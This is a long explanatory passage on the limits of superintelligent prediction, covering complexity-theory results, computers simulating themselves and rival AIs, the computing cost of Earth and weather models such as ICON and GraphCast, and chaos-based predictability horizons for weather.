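Arguments about the limits of superintelligence often rely on *complexity theory*, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but very hard to find.

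The standard example is *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on n true-or-false statements can all hold at once. Each condition gives three options, at least one of which must hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". There are 2^n combinations of true and false to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which says that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c above zero. If so, each additional statement multiplies the time by at least a constant factor.

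In October 2026 an AI at OpenAI proved this false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm runs in about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) time, apart from constant factors in the exponent. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic published its own proof a day later in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

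Many results about other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support. Fortnow's examples include results about finding a large group of points in a network that all connect to each other. If P and NP are different, 3-SAT still has no polynomial algorithm, but the time needed to solve it might grow as slowly as 2^√n. With 10,000 statements, that would be 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. The argument that a superintelligence could never solve such problems at useful sizes is now much weaker.

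The new algorithm itself is useless in practice. According to *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) by Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, the version with the best proven speed just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 statements and conditions. By comparison, Vazza's upper limit for the whole visible universe is less than 2^414 bits.

Two other assumptions were overturned the same month. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for n numbers, and for decades nobody had reduced the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced it to 1.9992 with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The paper also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points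 in a network, from 3 to 2.9995.

Complexity theorists had built a large theory on these assumptions, so the results matter a lot to them. But the speed-up for 3SUM is only a factor of n^0.0008. Ignoring constant factors, which would probably reduce the gain, a list of a trillion numbers takes about 2 percent less time. With a number for every atom in the Earth, the new method would be about 10 percent faster, and it would be twice as fast only with around 10^376 numbers. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for lists of whole numbers, so the speed-up may well grow.

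Some recent gains are larger. In October OpenAI cut the exponent for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, an operation many scientific programs perform constantly, from about 2.371 to 2.25. For matrices a million numbers wide, this alone would cut the number of operations about fivefold, again ignoring constant factors. In November OpenAI also proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for methods that use only ordinary arithmetic operations. Bill Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove this. AI research therefore finds both faster algorithms and permanent limits on how fast algorithms can be.

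Whether P equals NP is still open, and Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) argues that OpenAI's large release of proofs in early October did not bring an answer closer. The belief that P and NP differ also has better support than the assumptions that were disproved. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, points out that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A fast method for 3SUM does not have that consequence.

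Whether P = NP may matter less for simulation than one would expect. Programs already solve many 3-SAT problems that come up in practice, and in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) Fortnow asks what a proof that P = NP would make possible, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do. To run a simulation forward, the computer starts with a known state and applies the laws again and again, which requires no search. Except in exact quantum simulations, the work therefore grows only in proportion to the number of parts and steps. The atom-level simulation takes so much computing because both numbers are so large, and P = NP would not by itself reduce either. It would help with the searches around a simulation, such as finding a starting state that fits the measurements, or a coarse rule that passes Israeli and Goldenfeld's test.

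### A computer that has to simulate itself

A predictive simulation has to include everything on Earth that affects the outcome, and a computer that could simulate the planet would probably affect a great deal. Suppose it starts at noon and has until 12:30 to predict the state of the world at 1:00. At 1:00, the world will contain this computer, with the finished forecast in its memory. To predict the contents of that memory, the computer has to simulate itself making the forecast. The simulated computer then has to simulate another one, and so on forever.

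David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute turned this into a theorem. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, which the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* published in 2025, considers a computer that calculates the complete state of its own universe at some later time. Call the contents of its memory at that time n, and the state of everything else w. If the computer has already finished by then and kept its answer, its memory has to describe both:

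n = ⟨w, n⟩

The brackets mean that the two descriptions are joined into one. A finite memory can't contain a full copy of itself plus something else, so this is impossible. The computer must therefore finish later than the moment it simulates, which keeps time compression below 1 in any exact simulation that includes the computer.

Wolpert also proves that a computer can simulate itself exactly if it may finish late, so the endless regress is not the real obstacle. The proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which makes it possible to write a program that works with a complete description of itself. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer records the state of the world at the start and then only counts until the chosen moment, which makes its own state at that moment easy to describe. It calculates what everything else was doing afterwards. Wolpert admits that this is a mild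 form of cheating. The answer is complete and correct, but it comes too late to be a forecast.

His proof also assumes that the computer can keep adding memory, which a machine on Earth can do only until it has used up the planet's matter. At the level of atoms, a computer made from part of the Earth would run out of memory long before it had described the rest, so self-simulation isn't the main problem.

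The theorem doesn't rule out ordinary forecasts. Wolpert allows the "universe" to be a coarse version of the real one, so the limit applies at any level of detail that includes the full contents of the computer's memory. A model with kilometre-wide cells leaves those contents out. The area that Klocke and colleagues simulated included the site of their own supercomputer, and the model still ran far faster than real time. This caused no regress, because the supercomputer affects the weather only by adding a little heat.

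An approximate self-model can work even when the forecast changes what happens. Suppose a computer predicts what share of drivers will take the motorway tomorrow and publishes its prediction. If people expect a crowded motorway, some will go another way. Let f(p) be the share who take the motorway after hearing the forecast p, and suppose that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If the computer ignored its own influence, it would predict 90 percent, and only 36 percent would take the motorway. It can instead solve p = 0.9 − 0.6p to find the forecast that will still be right after people hear it, which is about 56 percent. The computer accounts for its own influence through a single number, its forecast, without simulating its circuits.

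This fails with someone who hears the prediction and is determined to do the opposite. The computer's owner could keep the prediction secret, but then couldn't act on it in any way that this person would notice.

### Rival AIs

A superintelligence can summarise itself in this way because it knows what it is going to publish, but it doesn't know this about other AIs. If a rival is running a computation that has no shortcut, the superintelligence can find out exactly what the rival will do only by running the same computation. This takes more work as rivals become better and more numerous.

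Suppose the simulator has computing power S, all other AIs together use R, and the simulation has to reach a time compression of c. Running exact copies of the others then requires

S ≥ cR

To stay ten times faster than real time, the simulator would need at least ten times as much computing power as all the other AIs combined, or about 91 percent of the total. It would need even more to simulate people and everything else. It would also need the other AIs' software and a record of all their inputs, which their owners would have good reason to keep secret.

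Faster chips don't help if everyone gets them. The earlier formula for the time until the gap closes, T = G / r, assumes that the target stands still. If the computing power that the simulation requires grows by q orders of magnitude a year, the formula becomes

T = G / (r − q)

A simulator that starts five orders of magnitude short of its target and gains one order a year closes the gap in five years if the target stays fixed. If the target grows by 0.8 orders a year, closing the gap takes twenty-five years, and if the target grows as fast as the simulator, the gap never closes.

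A world full of AIs might be much harder to simulate than today's world, but mainly for a simulation that has to follow every important decision. The AIs would matter less to a kilometre-scale model, which has no minds in it, or to an atom-level simulation, because better AI doesn't give the Earth more atoms. Each AI may be easier to simulate than a person, because anyone with its software can run an exact copy, which nobody can do with a brain. But AIs can think faster than people, and there can be far more of them. A rival AI could also base some of its choices on random noise from its hardware, and then even a perfect copy would choose differently.

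Coarse models help here too. A weak chess player can predict with great confidence that a champion program will win, without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, a superintelligence might forecast that a rival company's AI will find a cheaper battery within a year, but to know which battery, it would probably have to do most of the research itself.

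## What Earth models on today's computers can do

Weather and climate models are the closest thing to a planet simulation that anyone has built. In today's best models, the computing power needed rises quickly as the simulation becomes more detailed.

### Inside the ICON run

In 2025, Klocke and colleagues ran ICON, a model that a group of German and Swiss research institutes and weather services develops. It ran on 20,480 chips, about 87 percent of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. Each chip, called a GH200, combines a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once, with an ordinary processor.

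ICON divides the Earth's surface into triangles of about 1.5 square kilometres, with layers of air above them and layers of soil or water below. It stores the following:

| Part of the Earth | Triangles | Layers | Numbers in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 336 million | 90 | 12.5 | 3.8 × 10^11 |
| Sea and sea ice | 238 million | 72 | 5 | 0.9 × 10^11 |
| Chemistry and plankton in the sea | 238 million | 72 | 19 | 3.3 × 10^11 |
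| Soil | 98 million | 5 | 4 | 0.02 × 10^11 |
| Vegetation | 98 million | up to 11 plant types | 22 | up to 0.2 × 10^11 |

The 12.5 includes a half because ICON stores the wind on the edges that neighbouring triangles share. Altogether, the model has about 7.9 × 10^11 numbers, which modellers call degrees of freedom. It updates the air and land every ten simulated seconds and the sea every sixty. Every ten simulated minutes, the air and sea exchange energy, water and carbon. In the model, a hot afternoon over a forest can set off a thunderstorm, and the rain can change how much carbon the trees take up.

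ICON has no people, cities or land animals. It also has no solid Earth beneath the soil, so it can't produce an earthquake or a volcanic eruption. It doesn't simulate people's decisions to burn coal or cut down forests, so their effects must be supplied as inputs, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

Klocke and colleagues measured the record speed of 145.7 simulated days per day in a test that covered only three simulated hours and took about 74 seconds. They left out the model's startup time, and the model saved no results until the end. The run won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, a leading award for scientific computing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *ICON team receives international recognition for groundbreaking achievements in high-performance computing*.

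### Why finer grids cost so much

Halving the width of the cells means a simulation takes about eight times as much computation. Covering the same area takes four times as many cells, and the time step has to be half as long. A model calculates each cell's next state from that cell and its neighbours, so its results go wrong if the wind can blow past the neighbours within a single step. A jet stream of 100 metres a second covers a kilometre in ten seconds, most of the way across one of ICON's cells.

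Jiang Qingu, an engineer at China's weather agency, gives the same factor of eight in an interview with 郑 (2026), in *极端天气频发，气象预报冲向“5公里分辨率”*, and says it rises to about sixteen if the layers also become half as thick. ICON's settings come close to the factor-of-eight rule. Going from 10 km to 1.25 km takes 64 times as many cells and shortens the time step from 75 seconds to 10, which makes 480 times as much work. The rule predicts 512 times as much for the same three halvings of the grid spacing.

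Klocke and colleagues used the rule to compare ICON with two older models of the air and land. SCREAM is an American model that ran on the supercomputer Frontier, and NICAM is a Japanese one that ran on Fugaku. Both had much wider cells than ICON, so the last column gives an estimate of how fast each would have run with cells 1.25 km wide.

| Model | Cell width | Hardware | Time compression | Rescaled to 1.25 km |
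|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM | 3.25 km | 32,768 GPUs | 458 | 26 |
| NICAM | 3.5 km | 26% of Fugaku | about 365 | 17 |
| SD3 | 1.5 km | 24,576 GPUs | 205.7 | 119 |
| ICON | 1.25 km | 20,480 GH200 chips | 145.7 | 145.7 |

The rescaling corrects for cell width but not for the size of the computer. NICAM used only about a quarter of Fugaku. Even if it had run four times faster on the whole machine, it would still have reached less than half of ICON's speed.

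SD3 is a newer Chinese model. In *SD3*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present the model's speed of 205.7 simulated days per day as a record, surpassing ICON's. But by the same rescaling, SD3 is somewhat slower than ICON, and it has only a simplified ocean. Their case for its endurance is stronger, because ICON's test lasted three simulated hours, whereas SD3 has produced two ten-day forecasts a day for five years, with cells of 2.5 km over China and 6 km on average worldwide. A model that works for three hours may still crash or drift away from realistic weather in a longer run.

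*Climate prediction model breaks resolution records and removes 'popcorn-like' rain* (Dumé, 2026) reports the finest global run so far, with cells 220 metres wide. Researchers at the University of Tokyo simulated eight hours of the world's weather on the Fugaku supercomputer. A grid this fine has about ten billion columns of air. *220-meter global atmospheric model improves rainfall simulations* (Muser Press, 2026) reports that the finer cells removed small, intense bursts of rain that kilometre-scale models produce but real weather doesn't. But the simulated clouds still depended on how the model represented turbulence, and the run needed far too much computing for daily forecasts.

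### The price of one metre

The cube rule gives a rough price for any cell width. These are the times that ICON's 20,480 chips would take to simulate one day, if they had enough memory:

| Cell width | Computation compared with 1.25 km | Time to simulate one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 km | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 220 m | 180 | 30 hours |
| 100 m | 2,000 | 13 days |
| 10 m | 2 million | 37 years |
| 1 m | 2 billion | 37,000 years |

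Simulating the Earth in real time with metre-wide cells would take more than ten million computers like JUPITER. If each chip drew its maximum of 680 watts, these machines would use about nine times as much power as the world now gets from all energy sources. Both figures assume that the model keeps its 90 layers of air. If the layers became thinner in the same proportion as the cells became narrower, the computing required would rise by another factor of 1,250.

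Ten million JUPITERs would probably still be too slow to run a model with metre-wide cells in real time. ICON took about 0.07 seconds to calculate each ten-second step. With metre-wide cells, each step would cover only 0.008 seconds, and the computers would have to calculate it at least that quickly. Adding chips speeds up a step only while every chip has enough work. In one of the tests by Klocke and colleagues, the GPUs were already partly idle with 10,800 columns of air each, and in the metre-scale model each would have fewer than 2,000. Running in real time would therefore require faster chips and faster connections between them, as well as far more of both.

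A person would take up about one cell on this grid, but the model would not include people and would treat the space they occupy as air. It would also need a map of every building and tree as input, because at this scale they redirect the wind.

Even metre-wide cells would be far coarser than atoms. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, or more than 10^38 for every number ICON stores. An ICON cell near the ground that is 100 metres deep contains nearly 10^34 atoms, which the model describes with about a dozen numbers. With metre-wide cells, ICON would store about 10^18 numbers, but the Earth would still have almost 10^32 atoms for each one. An atom-by-atom simulation would also need time steps about 10^16 times shorter than ICON uses now.

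### Daily forecasts and digital twins

Weather services use much wider cells than the record-setting runs did, because they need a finished forecast several times a day and can't take over a whole supercomputer each time. 郑 reports that the main US global model has a grid spacing of 12.5 km and the European one 9 km, and that both are moving toward 5 km. China's weather agency has shown that its new model can produce a ten-day forecast at 5 km in an hour, which is a time compression of 240. Jiang estimates that producing the same forecast in two hours would take nearly 100,000 ordinary processors.

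The European Union's Destination Earth programme is also building *digital twins* of the Earth. A digital twin is a detailed computer model of a particular real thing. The programme's climate twin has run at about 0.6 simulated years a day, according to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF planned a set of runs from 1990 to 2050 with 5 km cells, using three different models. At 0.6 years a day, each run would take a little over three months.

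The climate twin simulates plausible versions of future decades. It can show what storms might be like in the 2040s, but it can't predict which town a storm will hit on a given day.

### Models that learn the weather

AI weather models skip most of the physics calculation. They learn from past weather records how the atmosphere tends to change, and apply this to current weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes three well-known ones, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast. GraphCast learned from four decades of weather on a grid with a spacing of 0.25 degrees, about 28 km at the equator. At each point it has six quantities at 37 heights and five more at the surface. That makes about 240 million numbers for the whole world, less than 1/3,000 as many as ICON has.

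In training, GraphCast is given the weather at some past time and predicts the weather six hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the recorded weather, adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. To forecast ten days ahead, GraphCast predicts six hours ahead forty times, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. ICON would need 86,400 of its ten-second steps to cover the same ten days.

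This greatly reduces the computation needed for forecasts. ECMWF runs an AI model called AIFS alongside its physics model, and *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that AIFS is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Some of the saving probably comes from AIFS's wider cells, since going from 9 km to 28 km would by itself cut a physics model's computation by a factor of about thirty.

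Whether AI forecasts are also more accurate depends on the test. In *AI and climate modeling update*, a review on the climate science blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) writes that AIFS and Google's WeatherNext 3 sometimes beat physics models on short-term forecasts. But Kocsis and Baran found the physics model's uncorrected forecasts substantially better than those of AIFS at every range they tested. In April 2026, Carbon Brief's *Climate modelling* page carried a report that traditional models still "outperform AI" at forecasting extreme weather. Extremes are hard for a model that learns from past weather, because the record contains few of them.

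AI models are also moving to finer grids. A Chinese team started with an AI model with a grid spacing of 0.7 degrees, left it unchanged, and trained additional parts to correct its output on finer grids. 冯 and 刘 (2026), in *打破算力瓶颈！一块显卡实现全球7公里级气象精细化预报*, report that the team reached 0.07 degrees, or about 8 km, in four weeks on a single graphics card. The new forecasts were more detailed, but in the lower atmosphere, where most weather happens, they were about as accurate as the original model's.

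The saving seems to be smaller at the scale of single storms. In *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet*, Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model called STRATA to imitate SCREAM. They had only 17 days of SCREAM's output, saved every ten minutes with cells 4.9 km wide. But distant weather can't affect a place within ten minutes, since even sound travels only about 200 km in that time. So they cut each snapshot of the world into about 1,500 squares and used each square as a separate training example, which gave them nearly four million.

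STRATA simulates about sixty times as many days as SCREAM on the same energy, although it has only 24 layers of air compared with SCREAM's 128. Its storms looked realistic for the 24 hours that Hu and colleagues tested, but errors in large-scale weather grew. Hu and colleagues also found that AI models need about ten times as much computation per grid point at this scale as on coarse grids, because small storms contain more information.

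These AI models still depend on physics models for their training data. STRATA was trained on SCREAM's output, and GraphCast on ERA5, a *reanalysis*. A weather centre makes a reanalysis by running a physics model through past decades and repeatedly correcting it with measurements. The model fills in the weather wherever nobody was measuring it.

AI models also become unreliable when conditions differ from their training data. Gavin reports that when researchers raised the temperature of the whole ocean in a set of AI models, the models gave very different and mostly unreliable answers. He explains that they learn correlations instead of physics. For example, they learn that the weather in a few hours will usually be much like the weather now, so they may barely react to a sudden warming. None of them can yet work out how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They can therefore be good at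 predictive simulation over a few days but poor at plausible simulation of a different Earth.

Gavin mentions training AI models on physics simulations with sudden, almost random changes in ocean temperature as a possible remedy. Real oceans don't behave like that, but the simulations might help a model learn what causes what. Producing the data would also require running the physics models in new ways.

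AI can also speed up the physics models themselves. Many climate models are old programs that can't run on GPUs, and rewriting one used to take years and cost millions of dollars. Gavin reports that in 2026, Koldunov and colleagues used AI agents to quickly translate a full ocean model into a form that runs on GPUs, without compromising its physics. A superintelligence could probably do this for every Earth model and find better methods as well. But under the cube rule, even a hundredfold cut in computation would make the cells only about 4.6 times narrower, or 270 metres wide instead of 1.25 km.

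## How far ahead the real Earth can be predicted

Even a fast, detailed weather model gives a wrong forecast if it starts from the wrong weather. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and because the weather is chaotic, even a tiny error in the starting state eventually spoils the forecast. No amount of computing power can extend a useful forecast past the *predictability horizon*, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from past averages.

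### Chaos on a pinball table

Heninger (2023) uses a simplified game of pinball to show how quickly chaos can defeat prediction. A ball moves without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the ball travels at least L = 5 centimetres from one disk to the next. The player knows the ball's path except for a small sideways error, db. Each bounce enlarges the error in three steps:

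1. The disk is curved, so a ball that arrives slightly to one side hits a surface with a slightly different tilt. The tilt differs by at least db / R.
2. The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is twice as large, at least 2db / R.
3. As the ball crosses to the next disk, the path the player expects and the real path move apart. By the time it arrives, the sideways error is at least 2L / R times db, or five times what it was.

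After N bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5^N. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. The player may then expect the ball to hit the middle of the next disk when it will miss the disk. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the game beyond twelve bounces, because nobody can position a ball more precisely than the width of an atom.

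Twelve bounces is probably too low. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the speed of a ball, but the limit matters less for heavy objects. For an 80-gram pinball moving at a metre a second, the smallest possible error is about 6 × 10^-18 metres, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. This is about 17 million times more precise than Heninger assumes, but the extra precision would add only about ten bounces. Vibrating atoms in the disks would probably ruin the prediction before the quantum limit did.

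### What better measurements gain

The same arithmetic applies to any system whose errors grow at a steady exponential rate. If errors double in a time D, an initial error ε₀ grows to ε₀ × 2^(t/D) after a time t. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, so the horizon is

T = D × log₂(E / ε₀)

Halving the initial error extends the forecast by one doubling time, however small the error already was. A thousandfold reduction in the error is about ten halvings, so it adds about ten doubling times.

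For large weather systems, D is about two days. In the simulations that Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran, the squared difference between the winds in similar forecasts doubled in about a day, so the difference itself took about two. At that rate, better measurements would gain the following:

| Measurements better by a factor of | Extra bounces of pinball | Extra days of weather |
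|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 | 40 |

Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. They suspect this is why weather forecasts have improved at a steady pace while computing power grew exponentially. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) put the longest useful forecast at about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier, a gain of about one day per decade.

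### A ceiling for any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some abilities have a ceiling. A superintelligence might barely outperform people at a task because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is too hard for anyone, like predicting a chaotic system far ahead. Better instruments and more careful arithmetic can remove some of the initial error, but heat and quantum effects always leave some.

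The statistics of a chaotic system are often easy to predict even when its exact behaviour is not. Someone who has watched a thousand games of pinball can say how often the ball stays between the disks for more than five bounces, even though nobody can say where it will be after thirty. Climate models rely on the same difference when they simulate future decades.

Even the statistics can be unpredictable in two cases. Chaos can be *multistable*, meaning the system can settle into different long-term patterns depending on how it starts. On a pinball table with two sets of disks, one close together and one far apart, the first bounce might decide which set the ball ends up in. Chaos can also be *non-stationary*, meaning the statistics themselves change unpredictably, as they would if the disks kept moving chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns in such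 systems that people have missed, but that it could not recover the information that chaos has made unpredictable.

These limits apply only to predictive simulation. In a plausible simulation, a small change in the starting state just produces a different possible history. If the chaos is non-stationary, nobody can tell how typical that history is, but it could still have happened.

### Why the weather has a firmer limit

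The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely, although the formula for T suggests they could. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids follow exact laws but look, to any observer, just like fluids whose future is partly random. Laplace's intelligence could predict such a fluid because it knows the starting state perfectly. Anyone with even a tiny error in their knowledge of that state would lose track of the fluid after a fixed time.

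The reason is that small movements of air change faster than large ones. A storm system lasts for days, a thundercloud for an hour or so, and a gust for seconds. An error in the gusts soon spreads to the cloud, and later to the storm. *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (2019) gives the example of a forecaster who refines the resolution of a model and its measurements from 10 km to 5 km. This lengthens the forecast only slightly, and going from 5 km to 2.5 km adds even less.

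Measuring ever smaller eddies extends the forecast by only a finite amount. In a common theory of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to change is proportional to its size to the power of 2/3, so an eddy half as wide changes in 63 percent of the time. If errors take 60 minutes to spread from eddies 10 km wide to eddies 20 km wide, they take 38 minutes to spread from 5 km to 10 km, 24 minutes from 2.5 km to 5 km, and so on. Even with infinitely many steps, the total is only about 2 hours and 40 minutes, including the first 60 minutes. Perfect knowledge of every eddy narrower than 10 km would therefore extend the forecast by less than two hours.

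Lorenz's simple model put the limit for predicting the whole atmosphere at a little over two weeks. As Vonich and Hakim (2025) point out in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Jule Charney and colleagues had already arrived at two weeks in 1966, using an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his model left out some of the processes that create and weaken real storms.

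Researchers can't rerun the real atmosphere with one small change, so they run a model at least twice from slightly different starting states and measure how quickly the forecasts separate. Lorenz (1982) already described this as common practice.

Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's forecasting model, which has 9 km cells, to estimate how much longer forecasts would stay useful if measurements were more accurate. They ran ten forecasts from each of six dates in December 2015 and June 2016, with starting states that differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, then repeated the runs with differences a tenth as large. They concluded that cutting today's errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, to about fifteen, but would help much less with small events such as thunderstorms.

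In one example, ECMWF's forecast from 24 December 2015 failed to predict a severe cold spell in northern Europe fifteen days later. Zhang and colleagues changed the starting state by much less than today's measurement error and ran the model again. The second run predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal or slightly above.

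Selz and Craig tested ten sizes of initial error, from today's level down to a thousandth of it. They ran the physics model ICON for 45 simulated days each time, with grid cells at least 20 km wide. The horizon grew as the logarithmic rule predicts until the errors were down to about a tenth of today's. After that, each cut gained less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on how much error a user will accept, but it is far less than the twenty extra days in the table. Vonich and Hakim report that other experiments of this kind have given somewhat longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

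All these experiments measure how predictable a model is, and the real atmosphere may differ. Selz and Craig didn't have enough computing power to run ICON for 45 days with cells fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. Shorter runs with 2.5 km cells suggest that the coarser versions underestimate how fast tiny errors grow, so the real limit could be lower.

### AI models without a butterfly effect

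Tiny disturbances can eventually change the weather across the world, which is popularly called the *butterfly effect*. In the finest ICON run, tiny differences in the starting state first grew in thunderstorms, and the squared difference in the winds increased about 100,000-fold in twelve hours. The differences then spread outward from the storms and grew more slowly in larger weather systems.

AI weather models mostly lack the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran ICON, a physics-based model, and Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, on the same five versions of one day's starting weather. The versions differed by a thousandth of today's measurement errors. In Pangu-Weather, the squared difference in the winds only about tripled in three days, and was then about 100,000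 times smaller than in ICON. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

In 2026 Selz and Craig tested six AI models, and none of them reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some, including GraphCast, showed fast early error growth and a predictability limit of roughly 15 to 17 days, but the growth came from numerical noise and was unrelated to where it was raining. In two of the models, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also struggled to reproduce the fast growth of small errors.

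*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of air. AI models learn how these movements affect large weather systems on average, but not how the movements spread errors. The researchers tested this idea on four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, somewhat like a butterfly effect, and forecasts were useful for 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, so accumulated small mistakes may explain part of the difference.

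They also trained an AI model to run the weather backwards, and it was accurate for 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible with the real atmosphere, where friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states. The model seems to have learned a smoother system than the real one, which makes it useful as a coarse model but poor evidence about how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

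The missing butterfly effect does little harm to today's forecasts because their starting errors are so large. According to Selz and Craig, the effect would become the main source of error only if starting errors fell to about 10 to 20 percent of their current size.

### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

The strongest evidence against a two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim's 2025 experiment. They used a version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 km at the equator, and searched for starting states that would have produced much better forecasts. The method works as follows:

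1. GraphCast makes a two-day forecast from the recorded weather.
2. A program compares the forecast with what really happened.
3. The program works backwards through GraphCast to find how each number in the starting state affected the error, and changes all of them slightly to reduce it.
4. After many repetitions, it extends the forecast by three days and starts again, up to a limit of 14 or 32 days.

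Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times in 2020. After ten days, the squared error was 86 percent lower on average, and the worst case improved by 77 percent. They extended 61 of the cases to 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a standard measure and were still detectably better than ordinary GraphCast forecasts after 33 days.

The method requires data on the later weather, so it can't produce a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim argue that it still shows a suitable starting state exists, which shouldn't be possible if small errors always ruin a forecast within two weeks. They think errors in small movements of air may affect large weather systems only weakly.

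But GraphCast also makes mistakes, and a wrong starting state can cancel them out. If a clock loses ten minutes a day, setting it ten minutes fast today will make it right tomorrow. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced the error in four-day forecasts by 62 percent in GraphCast but by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, which was Pangu-Weather's largest improvement at any range. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because Pangu-Weather doesn't use all the numbers that the program had adjusted, but much of the gain seems to be specific to GraphCast.

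A few of the changes probably correct real errors. On average, the changes strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5, the record Vonich and Hakim started from. But adding the average change to every starting state, which requires much less hindsight, reduced forecast errors by only 1 to 2 percent over thirty days.

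*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) defends the longer limit by arguing that the two-week limit applies to predicting the complete state of the atmosphere, and that some large-scale patterns stay predictable for longer. On this view, the patterns are a property of the atmosphere, so the method should also work with other AI models. Nobody had tested this when the paper appeared.

In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim's *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* cast doubt on their earlier interpretation. They left the starting weather alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. This reduced the total error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent they got by adjusting the starting weather. A better forecast therefore isn't enough to tell whether the starting weather or the model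 was wrong.

They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this rule, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent, compared with 79 percent without it. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure whether the thirty-day result is evidence about the atmosphere's real limit, because the method may just be fitting each stretch of weather after the fact. The better-supported estimate is still that particular weather systems can be predicted about two weeks ahead, or perhaps three.

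### Measuring the starting state

Today's forecasts still fall several days short of that limit, so better measurements would help. Satellites measure radiation from the air and the surface worldwide. Weather balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations measure the air directly, but their measurements are far denser in rich countries than over the oceans. Balloons go up from roughly a thousand places, usually once or twice a day. Below the sea surface, about 4,000 drifting floats, or one for each area of ocean about the size of Portugal, each measure the top two kilometres of water every ten days.

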